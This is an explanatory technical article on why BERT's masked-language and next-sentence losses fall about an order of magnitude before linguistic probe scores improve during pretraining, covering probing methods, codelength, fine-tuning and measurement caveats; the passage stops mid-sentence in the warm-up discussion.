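# Why masked-language and next-sentence losses fall before linguistic probes improve during pretraining

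## The two BERT losses and how a checkpoint is tested

BERT is a language model that four Google researchers introduced in 2018. It turns each word in a passage into a list of numbers, which other programs can use to find names, answer questions or judge the tone of a review. It does not write text. BERT first goes through a long stage called pretraining, in which it is trained on two artificial exercises using raw text, each with its own error score, called a loss. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) tracked pretraining from the start. They found both losses falling after about 100 updates of the network, while simple classifiers that read grammar and meaning off its internal numbers improved steeply only between about 1,000 and 10,000 updates. The puzzle is how the network can get better at predicting words for so long before the classifiers show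 much improvement on grammar.

### From text to vectors

BERT receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "milk" is one token, while "flightless" splits into "flight" and "less". The standard vocabulary has 30,522 entries, according to the *BERT* documentation page for Hugging Face's software library.

Each token starts with a vector, a list of 768 numbers, that depends only on the token itself, its position and which of two text segments it belongs to. Twelve layers then revise this vector in turn. Each layer mixes in information from the tokens to its left and right, so by the upper layers the vector for "milk" can contain information about "gallon" and "bought". The starting vector and its twelve revised versions are the token's thirteen hidden vectors. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, about 110 million numbers that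 determine how the layers mix this information.

### The masked-token loss and the next-sentence loss

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates both tasks with the segments "the man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk". The training program joins the two into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator after each segment, and hides a few tokens, such as "went" and "of". In masked language modelling (MLM), the network predicts the hidden tokens from the rest of the sequence. In next-sentence prediction (NSP), it predicts whether the second segment followed the first in the source. It did in half the examples, and in the other half the program substitutes a random segment, such as one about penguins being flightless birds.

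For each hidden position the network converts the final-layer vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The MLM loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answers:

$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \ln p(x_t \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions the network must predict, $x_t$ is the original token at position $t$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text. Tokens outside $M$ contribute nothing. For the sentence pair, the network feeds the final vector of the front marker into a two-way classifier, and the loss for one pair is

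$$L_{\text{NSP}} = -\ln q(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $y$ is the true answer, "follows" or "does not follow". Training minimises the sum of the two averages. To take invented numbers, a network that gives "went" a probability of 0.2, "of" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "follows" a probability of 0.9 has an MLM loss of 1.15, an NSP loss of 0.11 and a total of 1.26.

The program selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with the mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues did this because the mask symbol never appears once BERT is in use, and because the network must keep a usable vector for every token if any token might be one it has to predict.

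The natural starting point for each loss is its value when the network gives every option equal probability. For MLM, each token in the vocabulary gets a probability of 1/30,522, so the loss is ln 30,522, or about 10.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Next-sentence prediction has two options, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The sum is about 11.02 nats.

Real untrained networks come close to this. In *The MultiBERTs*, a set of BERT reproductions, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) followed the original code and drew the initial weights from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Weights that small produce output scores that are close together, so the predicted probabilities are nearly equal. Practitioners use the same arithmetic to catch bugs. The blog post *bias initialization* (2023) quotes the engineer Andrej Karpathy's advice to verify that a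 classifier's loss starts at the negative log of one over the number of classes. The actual starting loss tends to be slightly higher, because random differences between the scores, unrelated to the right answer, raise the loss on average.

Raising *e* to the power of the masked-language loss gives the number of equally likely candidates that would produce that loss. A loss of 10.33 corresponds to all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, a loss of 7 to about 1,100, and a loss of 3 to about 20. An early drop of three nats therefore divides the number of candidates by about 20, but it doesn't show how the network ruled the others out. The NSP loss has much less room to fall. It makes up about 6% of the total loss at the start, and a network that has learned nothing about sentence pairs can keep it at 0.693 by giving both labels equal probability.

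### Steps, checkpoints and warm-up

A training step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. For BERT a batch is 256 sequences, but sequences vary in length, so after the same number of steps, a model in one study can have trained on several times as much text as a model in another. Devlin and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per sequence, or roughly 130,000 per step, but capped sequences at 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report 133 million tokens for their first 10,000 steps, or about 13,300 per step.

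A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, saved at some step, that researchers can examine as if training had stopped there. Sellam and colleagues released 25 BERTs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, each trained for two million steps. For five of these runs, they also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 after that. The first checkpoint comes well after the steep improvement in the probes, so researchers have to train a model and save earlier checkpoints to observe that improvement.

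How far a step moves the weights depends on the learning rate. BERT's training begins with a warm-up, during which the rate climbs from zero to a peak of 0.0001 at step 10,000. The rate then declines for the rest of the run. The warm-up is meant to avoid large, erratic moves while the weights are still random. With a linear climb, the rate is 1% of its peak at step 100 and 10% at step 1,000. The whole stretch from the first fall in the losses to the end of the probes' steep rise lies inside the warm-up, so a hundred steps near the start of that stretch can move the weights far less than a hundred steps near its end.

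### Linear probes

BERT's two losses are computed from the probabilities it assigns to masked tokens and to whether one sentence follows another. Linguistic probes test how well a separate model can predict linguistic properties from BERT's hidden states. By definition, neither measure has to improve when the other does.

To build a probe, researchers take text that people have labelled, for instance with the part of speech of every word. They run the text through a frozen checkpoint and train only a small classifier to predict the labels from the hidden vectors. On "he bought a gallon of milk", a good part-of-speech probe would label "bought" a verb and "milk" a noun.

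Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a linear probe, about the simplest kind there is. It first blends a token's thirteen vectors into one,

$$h' = \sum_{i=0}^{12} \alpha_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the vector from layer $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ are learned along with the rest of the probe, which lets it favour the layers where the label is easiest to read. It then multiplies $h'$ by a matrix $\theta$ with 768 rows and one column per label, and the label with the highest score wins. For the 51 part-of-speech tags in their data the matrix has 39,168 entries, tiny beside BERT's 110 million weights. A larger probe might work the labels out for itself, and its success would then say little about BERT. Simplicity has a price too. The same linear probe stayed mostly around chance on question answering, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put this down to the probe being too weak for the task.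 A low probe score can mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form a linear reader cannot use.

Plain accuracy is a poor way to score these probes because many label sets are lopsided. If 95 of every 100 tokens are not part of a name, a probe that always predicts "no name" is 95% accurate but finds no names. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all classes equally, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's true members that it finds). In this example, the probe gets an F1 of 0.97 on "no name" and 0 on "name", for a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

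Even macro-F1 needs a baseline, because a probe can do better than guessing on an untrained network. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured F1 above 60% at step 0 for part of speech and for coreference, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. They think memorisation is the likely explanation. An untrained network still gives "milk" much the same random vector wherever it appears, and a probe can learn that this vector usually goes with the label "noun". The untrained network's score is the random-model baseline, and only a later checkpoint's improvement over it can be credited to pretraining.

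### Codelength

Two probes can reach the same score with very different amounts of effort, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, devised a measure that includes the effort. Imagine a sender who has the hidden vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps, since labels that it predicts confidently and correctly cost almost nothing to send, but the receiver needs the probe as well, and describing it takes bits. The codelength is the total bill:

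$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The sum is the data codelength, where $x_i$ is a hidden representation and $y_i$ its label. The other term is the length of the probe's description, measured by how far the trained distribution over probe weights, $\beta$, is from a distribution $\gamma$ that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Voita and Titov chose a $\gamma$ that favours weights near zero, which gives simple probes shorter descriptions. Like the MLM loss, the data codelength is a negative log-probability of the right answers, but it is in bits and summed instead of averaged.

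Two probes can be equally accurate but have different codelengths. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and four possible labels. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to encode, or 2,000 bits in all. Probes A and B, trained on vectors from two different checkpoints, both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on 900 tokens and 0.05 on the 100 tokens they get wrong. With either probe, the labels take 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 4.322, or about 569 bits. But probe A uses a few large weights, while probe B needs many finely tuned ones, which take more bits to describe.

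| Invented figures | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Data cost (bits) | 569 | 569 |
| Cost of describing the probe (bits) | 200 | 900 |
| Codelength (bits) | 769 | 1,469 |

Accuracy rates the two checkpoints equal. Codelength picks out the one whose vectors separate the labels more cleanly.

Something similar happens with real data. Voita and Titov probed ELMo, a language model that came shortly before BERT, for genuine part-of-speech tags and for control tags assigned at random to each word type. On ELMo's lowest layer the probe was *more* accurate on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%, because it could memorise them, but the code for the random tags was much longer, 267 kilobits against 163. When they replaced ELMo's upper layers with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy on the first of those layers dropped only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the codelength rose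 from 209 to 273 kilobits. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore report codelength as a percentage of what the step-0 model needs, so that the measure includes the random-model baseline.

### Fine-tuning

Probing leaves the checkpoint's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning continues training all of them on a particular task, usually with one small new output layer on top. People normally use BERT by fine-tuning it, so fine-tuned scores show how good a starting point a checkpoint is in practice. They are harder to interpret as evidence of what the checkpoint already contains, because the extra training can supply missing knowledge. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that fine-tuning could reach final performance on part-of-speech tagging from a network with no pretraining at all. On tasks like that, a good fine-tuned score at an early checkpoint is almost no evidence of what pretraining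 had achieved by then. Fine-tuned scores are more informative on tasks where a model that starts untrained performs worse.

### Pairs of sentences

Both methods so far train something on labelled examples. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar without that step, because a trained classifier makes it hard to separate what the model learned in pretraining from what the classifier learned from the labels. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a minimally different unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. The majority vote of human judges matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

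BERT needs a workaround here. A model that predicts text from left to right can multiply up the probability of a sentence word by word, but BERT uses context on both sides and has no such total. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore mask each token in turn, note the log-probability that the model gives to the original, and add these up:

$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

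This pseudo-log-likelihood stands in for the sentence's probability. In an example from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), BERT passes because it gives "These patients do respect themselves" an average score of −0.8 and the version with "himself" a lower score of −6.0.

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows that this scoring method inflates the scores of rare words that split into several tokens, because masking one fragment leaves its neighbours visible and makes it too easy to guess. The paper proposes also masking the fragments to the right within the same word, and the choice between the two methods changes BLiMP results. A program generates BLiMP's sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) finds them often implausible in meaning and low in structural variety. Warstadt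 and colleagues had anticipated the objection about implausibility, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness should cancel out in the comparison. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't address the lack of variety, which limits how far a good score generalizes beyond the templates.

Unlike probes and fine-tuning, BLiMP scores a model from the same output probabilities as the MLM loss, without training a separate classifier. If BLiMP accuracy also lags behind the loss, the difficulty of reading hidden vectors cannot fully explain the lag. BLiMP accuracy could still lag because the loss averages over every kind of masked token, while a BLiMP pair usually depends on a single word. The average can drop a long way through better predictions of tokens that have nothing to do with whether "girls" goes with "themselves".

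## The BERT study that found the lag

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed the earliest trained checkpoint that Sellam and colleagues had released, from step 20,000, and found that it already contained nearly as much information as the final model for many tasks. Performance in larger models had also levelled off by the first available checkpoint. The team therefore trained BERT through the missing early steps themselves. They logged the two losses during training and found the lag by comparing the loss curves with the probe results.

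### Retraining the first 20,000 steps

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues started with the same five untrained networks that Sellam and colleagues used for their five checkpointed runs. Each network has its own seed, a number that fixes its random starting weights. The team trained these networks again with matching settings and saved copies at step 10, every 100 steps up to 1,000, and every 1,000 steps up to 19,000, for 29 new checkpoints per seed. They continued the runs to step 40,000 to check them against the official checkpoints. Müller-Eberstein's page for the public release, *EarlyBERTs*, lists 31 checkpoints per seed because the release also includes steps 20,000 and 40,000.

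The official runs' corpus is not public, so the team assembled a slightly different one from open copies of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books. Their corpus has 109 million sentence pairs and 5.7 billion tokens. At 256 pairs per step, 40,000 steps use about 10 million pairs, less than a tenth of the corpus. Each batch was new to the network, so the early fall in the losses can hardly come from memorising particular passages.

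The probe results from the new runs matched those from the official checkpoints at step 20,000 and followed the same course up to step 40,000, so it is reasonable to treat the two sets as one history. Each seed had 29 official checkpoints, including the untrained network, and 29 new ones, for a total of 290 models. The team trained a separate probe on each model for each of nine tasks, or 2,610 probes in all.

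The tasks range from labelling single words to classifying whole passages. For topic, sentiment and inference, the team gave every token the label of the whole text. A sentiment probe therefore has to classify a film review as favourable from the vector for "the" as well as from the vector for "wonderful". It can do this only if the network has spread information about the review across its tokens, so these tasks depend more on context than part-of-speech tagging does.

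### The losses and the probes on one timeline

The early fall was clearer in the MLM loss than in the NSP loss. The table lists both losses alongside the macro-F1 scores of the nine probes.

| Measure | What the network or probe predicts | Main improvement | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM loss | Hidden tokens | Starts at about step 100 | Falls until the new runs end at 40,000 |
| NSP loss | Whether the second segment follows the first | Starts at about step 100, less markedly | Falls until the new runs end at 40,000 |
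| Part of speech | One of 51 tags | 1,000–10,000 | Passes 90% of its final score by about 10,000 |
| Topic | Which of 20 mailing lists a message came from | 1,000–10,000 | Passes 90% of its final score by about 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | One of 69 categories of word meaning | 1,000–10,000 | Similar to part of speech, with more variation |
| Syntactic dependencies | One of 36 relations between a word and the word it depends on | 1,000–10,000 | Climbs slowly and settles near 100,000 |
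| Coreference | Whether a token belongs to an expression that shares its referent with another | 1,000–10,000 | Climbs slowly and settles near 100,000 |
| Named entities | 18 types, such as person or organisation | 1,000–10,000 | Still rises after 100,000 |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative | Early growth | Small second rise after 100,000 |
| Inference | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | Early growth | Small second rise after 100,000 |
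| Question answering | Whether a token belongs to the answer | Mostly near the 50% random baseline | Some improvement after 100,000 |

The gap spans more text than the step numbers may suggest. By step 100, the network had trained on about 1.3 million tokens and made some 190,000 predictions. It had trained on 13 million tokens by step 1,000 and 133 million by step 10,000. Even so, step 10,000 is only 0.5% of the way through the full two million steps.

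Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report the lag only in an appendix, where they plot the two losses for each batch up to step 40,000 and remark that these appear to fall "earlier by one order of magnitude" than probe scores and codelength improve. In the main text, they say only that both losses fell consistently. They did not define when a curve starts to improve, estimate the lag for each task or seed, or give a margin of error. The factor of ten is rough because it seems to come from comparing the curves by eye, and because the team logged the losses at every batch but could probe only saved checkpoints.

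The researchers did not test what causes the lag. They call their study "correlatory" and advise anyone interested in a particular task to train models with targeted interventions, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. Their timeline shows that the losses fall before probe performance improves, but not whether the improvement depends on that earlier fall.

The evidence for the steep improvement between 1,000 and 10,000 steps is stronger. It appeared across five seeds, with only minor differences in scores, and on different kinds of text. The team trained probes for parts of speech, named entities and coreference on newswire, broadcast news and magazines, then scored them on broadcast conversations, telephone calls and web pages. They also tested the dependency and sentiment probes on tweets. Scores were generally lower on the unfamiliar material, but the steep improvement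 remained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of probe on a different family of models, which predict text from left to right, and again found most of the improvement between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, although each of those steps contained about two million tokens.

### What the network learns late

The average over classes hides some large differences. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues scored each part of speech separately, most classes barely changed after step 10,000, but nouns kept improving. Among named entities, scores for times and numbers levelled off early, while those for people, organisations, products and events improved later.

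The classes learned early are mostly closed. English has few determiners and pronouns, and all of them appear constantly in the training text. Names and nouns are open classes, with new members appearing throughout training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues think the late gains come from the network encountering more of these entities and learning to represent them better. If so, part of the slow rise in named-entity scores reflects knowledge of the world more than knowledge of grammar.

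Different types of dependency also settled at different times. Relations involving function words, such as the link between "the" and "store", settled while nominal relations, such as a verb's link to its object, were still improving. Relations between clauses took until about step 100,000, and modifiers made stronger gains from then on. Sentiment and inference scores began their second rise at around the same time. The team hypothesized that the network was by then using its earlier knowledge of syntax to handle long-range context better, but they did not test this separately.

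The measured lag therefore depends on which label the probe predicts. Most of the learning would appear before step 10,000 with a probe for determiners, but would be spread over ten times as many steps with a probe for relations between clauses.

### Codelength on the same timetable

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that F1 and codelength, a measure they adopted from Voita and Titov, both lagged behind the losses by about an order of magnitude. Codelength can fall while F1 stays the same, so its lag makes it unlikely that F1 missed a large early improvement in how easily a linear probe could read the labels. The two measures together are therefore better evidence for a real delay than the F1 curves alone.

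The two measures diverged later in training. Part-of-speech F1 had converged by about step 10,000, but the codelength for the same labels kept shrinking. For coreference, question answering and inference, F1 rose little while codelength continued to fall. The difference was clearest for coreference, because the probe already scored high on the untrained network, so F1 had less room to rise during pretraining. For most tasks, both measures came close to 90% of their final level between 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

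### The angles between probes

A probe's score does not show whether two checkpoints store a property in the same way. Part-of-speech probes could score well on both even if the checkpoints separate nouns from verbs along quite different directions in their 768-dimensional vectors, so the team compared the probes themselves.

Each column of a linear probe's weight matrix is a direction in the space of the hidden vectors. Together the columns span a subspace, the part of the space that the probe uses. For two probes $A$ and $B$, the team first replaced each set of columns with perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. Calling these sets $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, they computed

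$$M = Q_A^{\top} Q_B, \qquad \phi_i = \arccos \sigma_i(M)$$

where $\sigma_i(M)$ are the singular values of $M$, the numbers that describe how strongly the two subspaces overlap. The angles $\phi_i$ run from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for directions with nothing in common. If each probe had only one column, $M$ would be a single number, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An overlap of 0.5 would then give 60°. Replacing the columns also removes differences of scale, so that a probe with all its weights doubled counts as the same probe.

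The angle between two random directions in 768 dimensions is nearly always within a few degrees of 90°. Each retrained network had the same starting weights as its original but trained on slightly different text. Probes from the two networks were about 60° apart, which confirms that the networks resemble each other. Probes from networks with different seeds were more than 80° apart at the same step. The random starting weights therefore affected where a network encoded linguistic information more than small changes in the text did.

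The angles between subspaces at successive checkpoints bear more directly on the lag. The team found especially large shifts after the first 100 steps, then smaller ones until about step 1,000. The subspaces moved by about 45° between checkpoints while probe scores rose steeply, and by 5° to 20° at the end of training. The hidden vectors therefore changed a good deal around the time the losses began to fall, but those early changes did little to make the linguistic labels easier for the probes to recover.

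These angles are poor evidence of how fast the probes' directions change. Checkpoints are mostly 100 steps apart before step 1,000 and 1,000 steps apart immediately after it, so a 45° shift in the steep phase covers ten times as many updates as most earlier shifts. Some of the early movement may also be noise, because a probe trained on representations with little relevant information can settle on different directions by chance. The learning rate does not fully explain the shifts either, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that some of the larger ones came while the rate was low.

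The same method can compare different tasks at one checkpoint. Parts of speech and dependencies occupied very similar subspaces, as expected for two kinds of syntactic information. The topic subspace was less similar to these and overlapped most with those for named entities and semantic tags. These similarities existed even in the untrained network, grew stronger between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and weakened towards the end of training. The team interprets this pattern as tasks sharing information first and specialising later.

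### The depth at which probes find information

To summarise the layer weights that each probe learns, the team used the centre of gravity, a measure that Tenney, Das and Pavlick introduced in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019):

$$\text{CoG} = \sum_{i=0}^{12} \alpha_i\, i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight on layer $i$, and the weights add up to one. A probe that puts all its weight on layer 6 has the same centre of gravity, 6, as a probe that puts half its weight on layer 1 and half on layer 11. This matters for the first checkpoints, where the full set of weights shows that the probes for dependencies, semantic tags and named entities draw on both early and late layers.

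Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the centre of gravity for every task dropped into the lower half of the network. The lower layers are closest to the starting vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding words. The losses were falling during the same period, but the probe scores had not yet risen sharply. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that context becomes useful from the bottom of the network upwards. The drop would also be consistent with the early fall in loss depending more on word frequencies than on context, though layer weights cannot show whether it did.

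From about step 1,000 to about step 10,000, the centres of gravity moved to higher layers as the probe scores rose. For "he bought a gallon of milk", this would mean that the probes came to rely more on vectors in which the network had combined "bought" with its neighbours, and less on vectors close to the entry for "bought" alone. Better use of context could plausibly explain the better scores, but the probes select their layers after the fact, and nobody in this study blocked the upper layers to see whether the scores would fall.

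The tasks took much longer to separate by layer. They drifted apart until about step 500,000, as syntax and simpler kinds of meaning settled in the middle layers, topic moved lower, and sentiment and inference moved higher. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* had made this ordering by depth well known from finished models. The new checkpoints show that it arises long after the probes have reached most of their final scores. Probing a BERT at step 10,000 would reveal most of the part-of-speech information but give a misleading picture of where it is in the finished network.

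Networks trained from different seeds also tend to make a property readable at a similar layer, but along almost unrelated directions within that layer.

### Fine-tuning from five points in training

Every result so far depends on a linear probe, which can miss information that fine-tuning might reveal. The team therefore fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million on all nine tasks. For tasks such as sentiment, they trained the classifier on the front marker's vector alone, which also removed the requirement that every token encode the whole text's label.

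Fine-tuning generally produced higher scores than probing, but the scores improved on much the same schedule. On most tasks, the largest gains came between the checkpoints at 1,000 and 20,000 steps. The losses had already been falling for about 900 steps by the first of these checkpoints, but most of the improvement in fine-tuned scores came later, so the delay is not confined to frozen probes.

This comparison is coarse because it has only five starting points. The team did not fine-tune from any checkpoint between the untrained network and step 1,000, so we can't tell from the results when the first improvement occurred. The stretch from step 1,000 to step 20,000 is also nineteen times as long as the one before it, and some of its larger gain may simply reflect the extra training. The checkpoint at step 5,000 helps narrow down the timing of the gains. It lies around the steepest part of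 the probe curves, but fine-tuning from it did not bring scores to the 90–95% of the maximum that most tasks reached from step 20,000.

Part-of-speech tagging was the exception, since it needs no pretraining for a good fine-tuned score. Dependencies are also a matter of syntax, but their fine-tuned scores improved substantially up to the last checkpoint. Question answering reached usable scores only from checkpoints beyond step 20,000. The linear probe's simplicity therefore does not fully explain its weak results on that task, because the early networks were also a poor starting point for fine-tuning, which is more flexible.

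On unfamiliar text, longer pretraining kept raising fine-tuned scores, especially for more complex tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that pretraining begins to help at around 10,000 steps for most traditional language tasks. They consider this relevant to languages with less text than English, because at least 60 languages in OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text, have enough for 10,000 steps.

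## How the size of the lag depends on the way it is measured

The tenfold lag that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues reported depends on what counts as the start of an improvement, the metric, the learning rate and the unit of training time. Most of these choices change the size of the lag without removing it. The learning-rate warm-up is the most serious concern because it may cause part of the delay.

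### Where an improvement begins

Step 100 is where the losses first dip, while step 1,000 is where the probe scores become steep. A curve can rise slowly for some time before it becomes steep, so a fair comparison needs one rule for both. Let the onset of a measure be the first step at which it has covered a fixed share $f$ of its total improvement:

$$s_f = \min\left\{t : \frac{m(t) - m(0)}{m(T) - m(0)} \ge f\right\}$$

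Here $m(t)$ is the loss or the probe score at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step considered. The lag is the probe's onset divided by the loss's onset.

The table applies this rule to an invented run. The loss starts at 10.33 nats, the value for uniform guessing, and ends at 1.38, which corresponds to the final masked-token perplexity of 3.99 that Devlin and colleagues report for BERT-base. The probe scores and step numbers are made up.

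| Share of total improvement | Loss at that point | Loss onset (step) | F1 at that point | Probe onset (step) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (start) | 10.3 | – | 60% | – | – |
| 5% | 9.9 | 150 | 61.8% | 1,200 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 2,000 | 77.5% | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 30,000 | 91.5% | 10,000 | 0.33 |

The probe is far behind the loss at the 5% threshold, slightly behind at 50% and ahead at 90%. Real runs could plausibly show the same reversal, because the MLM loss was still falling at step 40,000, long after the part-of-speech probe had passed 90% of its final score. Reaching 90% of the final score also differs from making 90% of the improvement. For the invented probe, 90% of the final score is 85.5%, which is 73% of the way from 60% to 95%.

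A low share of the total improvement is the right setting for testing the original claim, because that claim is about how the curves begin. A low share also depends less on where the run ends. If the loss had only reached 2.3 nats when training stopped, the 90% mark would move from 2.3 to 3.1 nats, while the 5% mark would move by only 0.05. But small improvements are hard to detect, and 5% of the invented probe's rise is less than two points of F1.

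### Saved checkpoints and logarithmic plots

The gaps between saved checkpoints make it harder to tell exactly when the probes begin to improve. If a probe began to improve at step 1,100, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues would first see it at step 2,000, nearly twice the true step. But the spacing can't produce a tenfold lag, because the team had ten checkpoints from step 100 to step 1,000 and the steep improvement came after them.

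The losses are noisy too. Each MLM value is an average over about 1,900 masked tokens, which is enough to date a fall of several nats quite closely. Each NSP value is an average over only 256 pairs, and the NSP loss has little room to fall, so the start of its fall is less certain.

A logarithmic axis gives steps 100 to 1,000 as much width as steps 100,000 to 1 million. On a 20-centimetre-wide linear plot of all two million steps, steps 100 to 1,000 would take up less than a tenth of a millimetre. The logarithmic axis also changes the shape of a curve. A score that rose by the same amount at every step until step 10,000 would complete 1% of its rise by step 100, 10% by step 1,000, and the other 90% between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The plot would show a flat start followed by a steep climb, so the steep phase is not evidence of a sudden change inside the network.

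The axis stretches both curves in the same way, so it can't explain why the loss bends at step 100 and the probe scores don't. It mainly affects how important the gap looks. The 900 steps from step 100 to step 1,000 are a tenfold increase in training time, but only 0.045% of the full run.

### Scores on an untrained network

Some probes already scored well at step 0, probably by memorising words, and these high starting scores could hide early progress. Suppose the first few hundred steps add some grammatical information to the vectors but also make different words harder to tell apart. The effects of these changes on the probe's F1 would cancel out, so F1 would stay flat even though the network had begun to learn grammar.

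Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) show in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that probe scores on some tasks have little room to rise during pretraining. They probed an untrained and a fully trained BERT with a small neural network, which is more powerful than a linear probe. Their F1 scores weight every example equally, so they are not comparable with macro-F1.

| Task | Untrained BERT | Trained BERT | 5% of the improvement (points) |
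|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 89.6 | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Part of speech | 83.9 | 97.5 | 0.7 |
| Dependencies | 77.3 | 95.5 | 0.9 |
| Relation between two marked words | 39.0 | 79.5 | 2.0 |

Scores varied by about half a point between probing runs and by about a point between separately pretrained BERTs. A single run could not reveal a 5% onset for coreference and could barely reveal one for part of speech. Scores on the relation task can rise by 40 points, so it would show the timing of an early gain much more clearly, but it was not among the nine tasks in the lag study.

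Codelength partly answers this objection, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured it relative to the untrained network and it still lagged. The strength of this evidence depends on the task. In Voita and Titov's tests on ELMo, training shortened the code for the first contextual layer by 23% for part of speech but only 8% for coreference, compared with a random layer. On the next layer up, the trained network needed more bits for coreference than the random one, 56.8 kilobits against 54.3. Voita and Titov also computed codelength from how well a probe predicts each new portion of data after training on the earlier ones. By this method, the trained layer needed 55 kilobits and the random layer 65. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used only the other method, which had favored the random layer. Their codelength curves therefore make a large hidden gain unlikely for part of speech, but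 they are weak evidence for coreference.

### Metrics that turn gradual progress into a jump

F1 depends only on which label gets the highest score. If the probability that a probe gives to "noun" for the word "milk" rises from 5% to 40% while "verb" stays at 45%, F1 doesn't change at all. It changes when "noun" overtakes "verb". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as

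$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where $Z_s$ is an underlying score that improves smoothly, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $A_s$ is the ability that a benchmark reports. In that work $s$ is the size of the model, but it could equally be the amount of training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this idea to challenge reports that large language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considers a task in which a model must get all $L$ tokens right. If each token is right with probability $p$, the model succeeds with probability of about $p^L$. For five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the success rate from 3% to 59%.

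"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the metric, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. Exact accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump with model size, but scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, small models that had appeared to fail completely scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

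Macro-F1 is a milder case. It scores one label at a time and averages over thousands of tokens, which normally cross their thresholds at different points in training, so the curve would jump only if many crossed together. Codelength uses the probability of the right label, so it has no threshold. It shows a similar lag, which suggests that thresholds explain little of the delay. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* includes a check with a continuous metric for the same reason. Later work on larger models, reported in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave other discontinuities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar finding by Du and colleagues, who saw some abilities appear below a certain pretraining loss even under continuous metrics.

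The loss curve depends on its scale too. In the invented run, a fall from 10.33 to 7 nats is 37% of the total improvement, but it removes about 96% of the equally likely candidates. If we convert the average loss into a probability for the right token, that probability rises from 0.00003 to 0.0009, less than 0.4% of its total rise to 0.25. On the probability scale, the MLM curve would look flat early and steep later.

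A plot of raw loss against F1 compares two different scales. Codelength is the closest comparison available because, like the MLM loss, it is based on log-probabilities. It also improves later than the loss, which is the best reason to think that the lag is more than an effect of the metric.

### How far the warm-up lets the weights move

During BERT's warm-up, the learning rate at step $t$ is $10^{-8}t$. The learning rates over the first $t$ steps sum to about $5 \times 10^{-9}\,t^2$, so ten times as many steps make the sum a hundred times larger.

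The sum matters because of AdamW, the method that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used to update the weights. Apart from a small correction, it changes each weight by

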